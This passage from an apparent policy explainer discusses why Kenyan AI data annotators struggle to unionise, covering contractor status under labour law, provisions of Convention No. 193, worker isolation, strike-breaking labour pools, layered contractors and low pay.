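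Kenyan labour law gives employees the right to join a union and bargain collectively, but CIPIT concludes that it leaves out annotators who work as contractors. They can still form an association, but platforms have no legal duty to negotiate with it. In many countries, competition law also restricts price agreements between self-employed people because it treats them as competing businesses.

Article 3 of Convention No. 193 would help, since it requires governments to respect freedom of association and collective bargaining throughout the platform economy, whatever a worker's employment status. Article 13 would require platforms to give organisations that represent platform workers information about their automated systems. The Data Labelers Association might be able to claim this information even if the law didn't recognise it as a trade union.

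Freelancers would still find it hard to organise. Employees of an outsourcing firm meet at work and can compare payslips, but freelancers work alone, often don't know who else is on a project and may have signed agreements that prevent them from discussing it. Many meet colleagues only on a platform's own Discord server, where the company can read what an organiser writes. People on borrowed accounts have even more reason to stay quiet, because a campaign for better conditions could expose them.

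A strike would also have to overcome the platforms' large reserves of workers. If 900 people in a pool of 1,000 refused a batch of 2,000 ten-minute tasks, the other 100 could finish it by working a little over three hours each. After weeks without tasks, they would have a strong incentive to do so. If the platform could also send the work to India or the Philippines, even a complete strike by Kenyan annotators might have no effect.

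Workers have more bargaining power when few others on a platform speak their language. If a client needed Somali transcripts by Friday and only 20 approved workers could produce them, the job would be delayed if 15 refused. But the 20 would first have to find each other, and a platform that expected a refusal could recruit more Somali speakers in advance.

Organisers also have to decide which company to bargain with, because several may stand between the client and the worker. If a union won a raise from the company closest to the workers, that company might not be able to afford it at the price it had accepted for the work. If the union approached the client instead, the client might say that its contractor was responsible for the workers' pay.

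Annotators have little money or time to spare for building an organisation. Members who earn around $170 to $200 a month can't pay large subscriptions, and many leave annotation when their projects end. The association can more easily do work that doesn't need a platform's agreement, such as training members, advising them about closed accounts and giving evidence to legislators.
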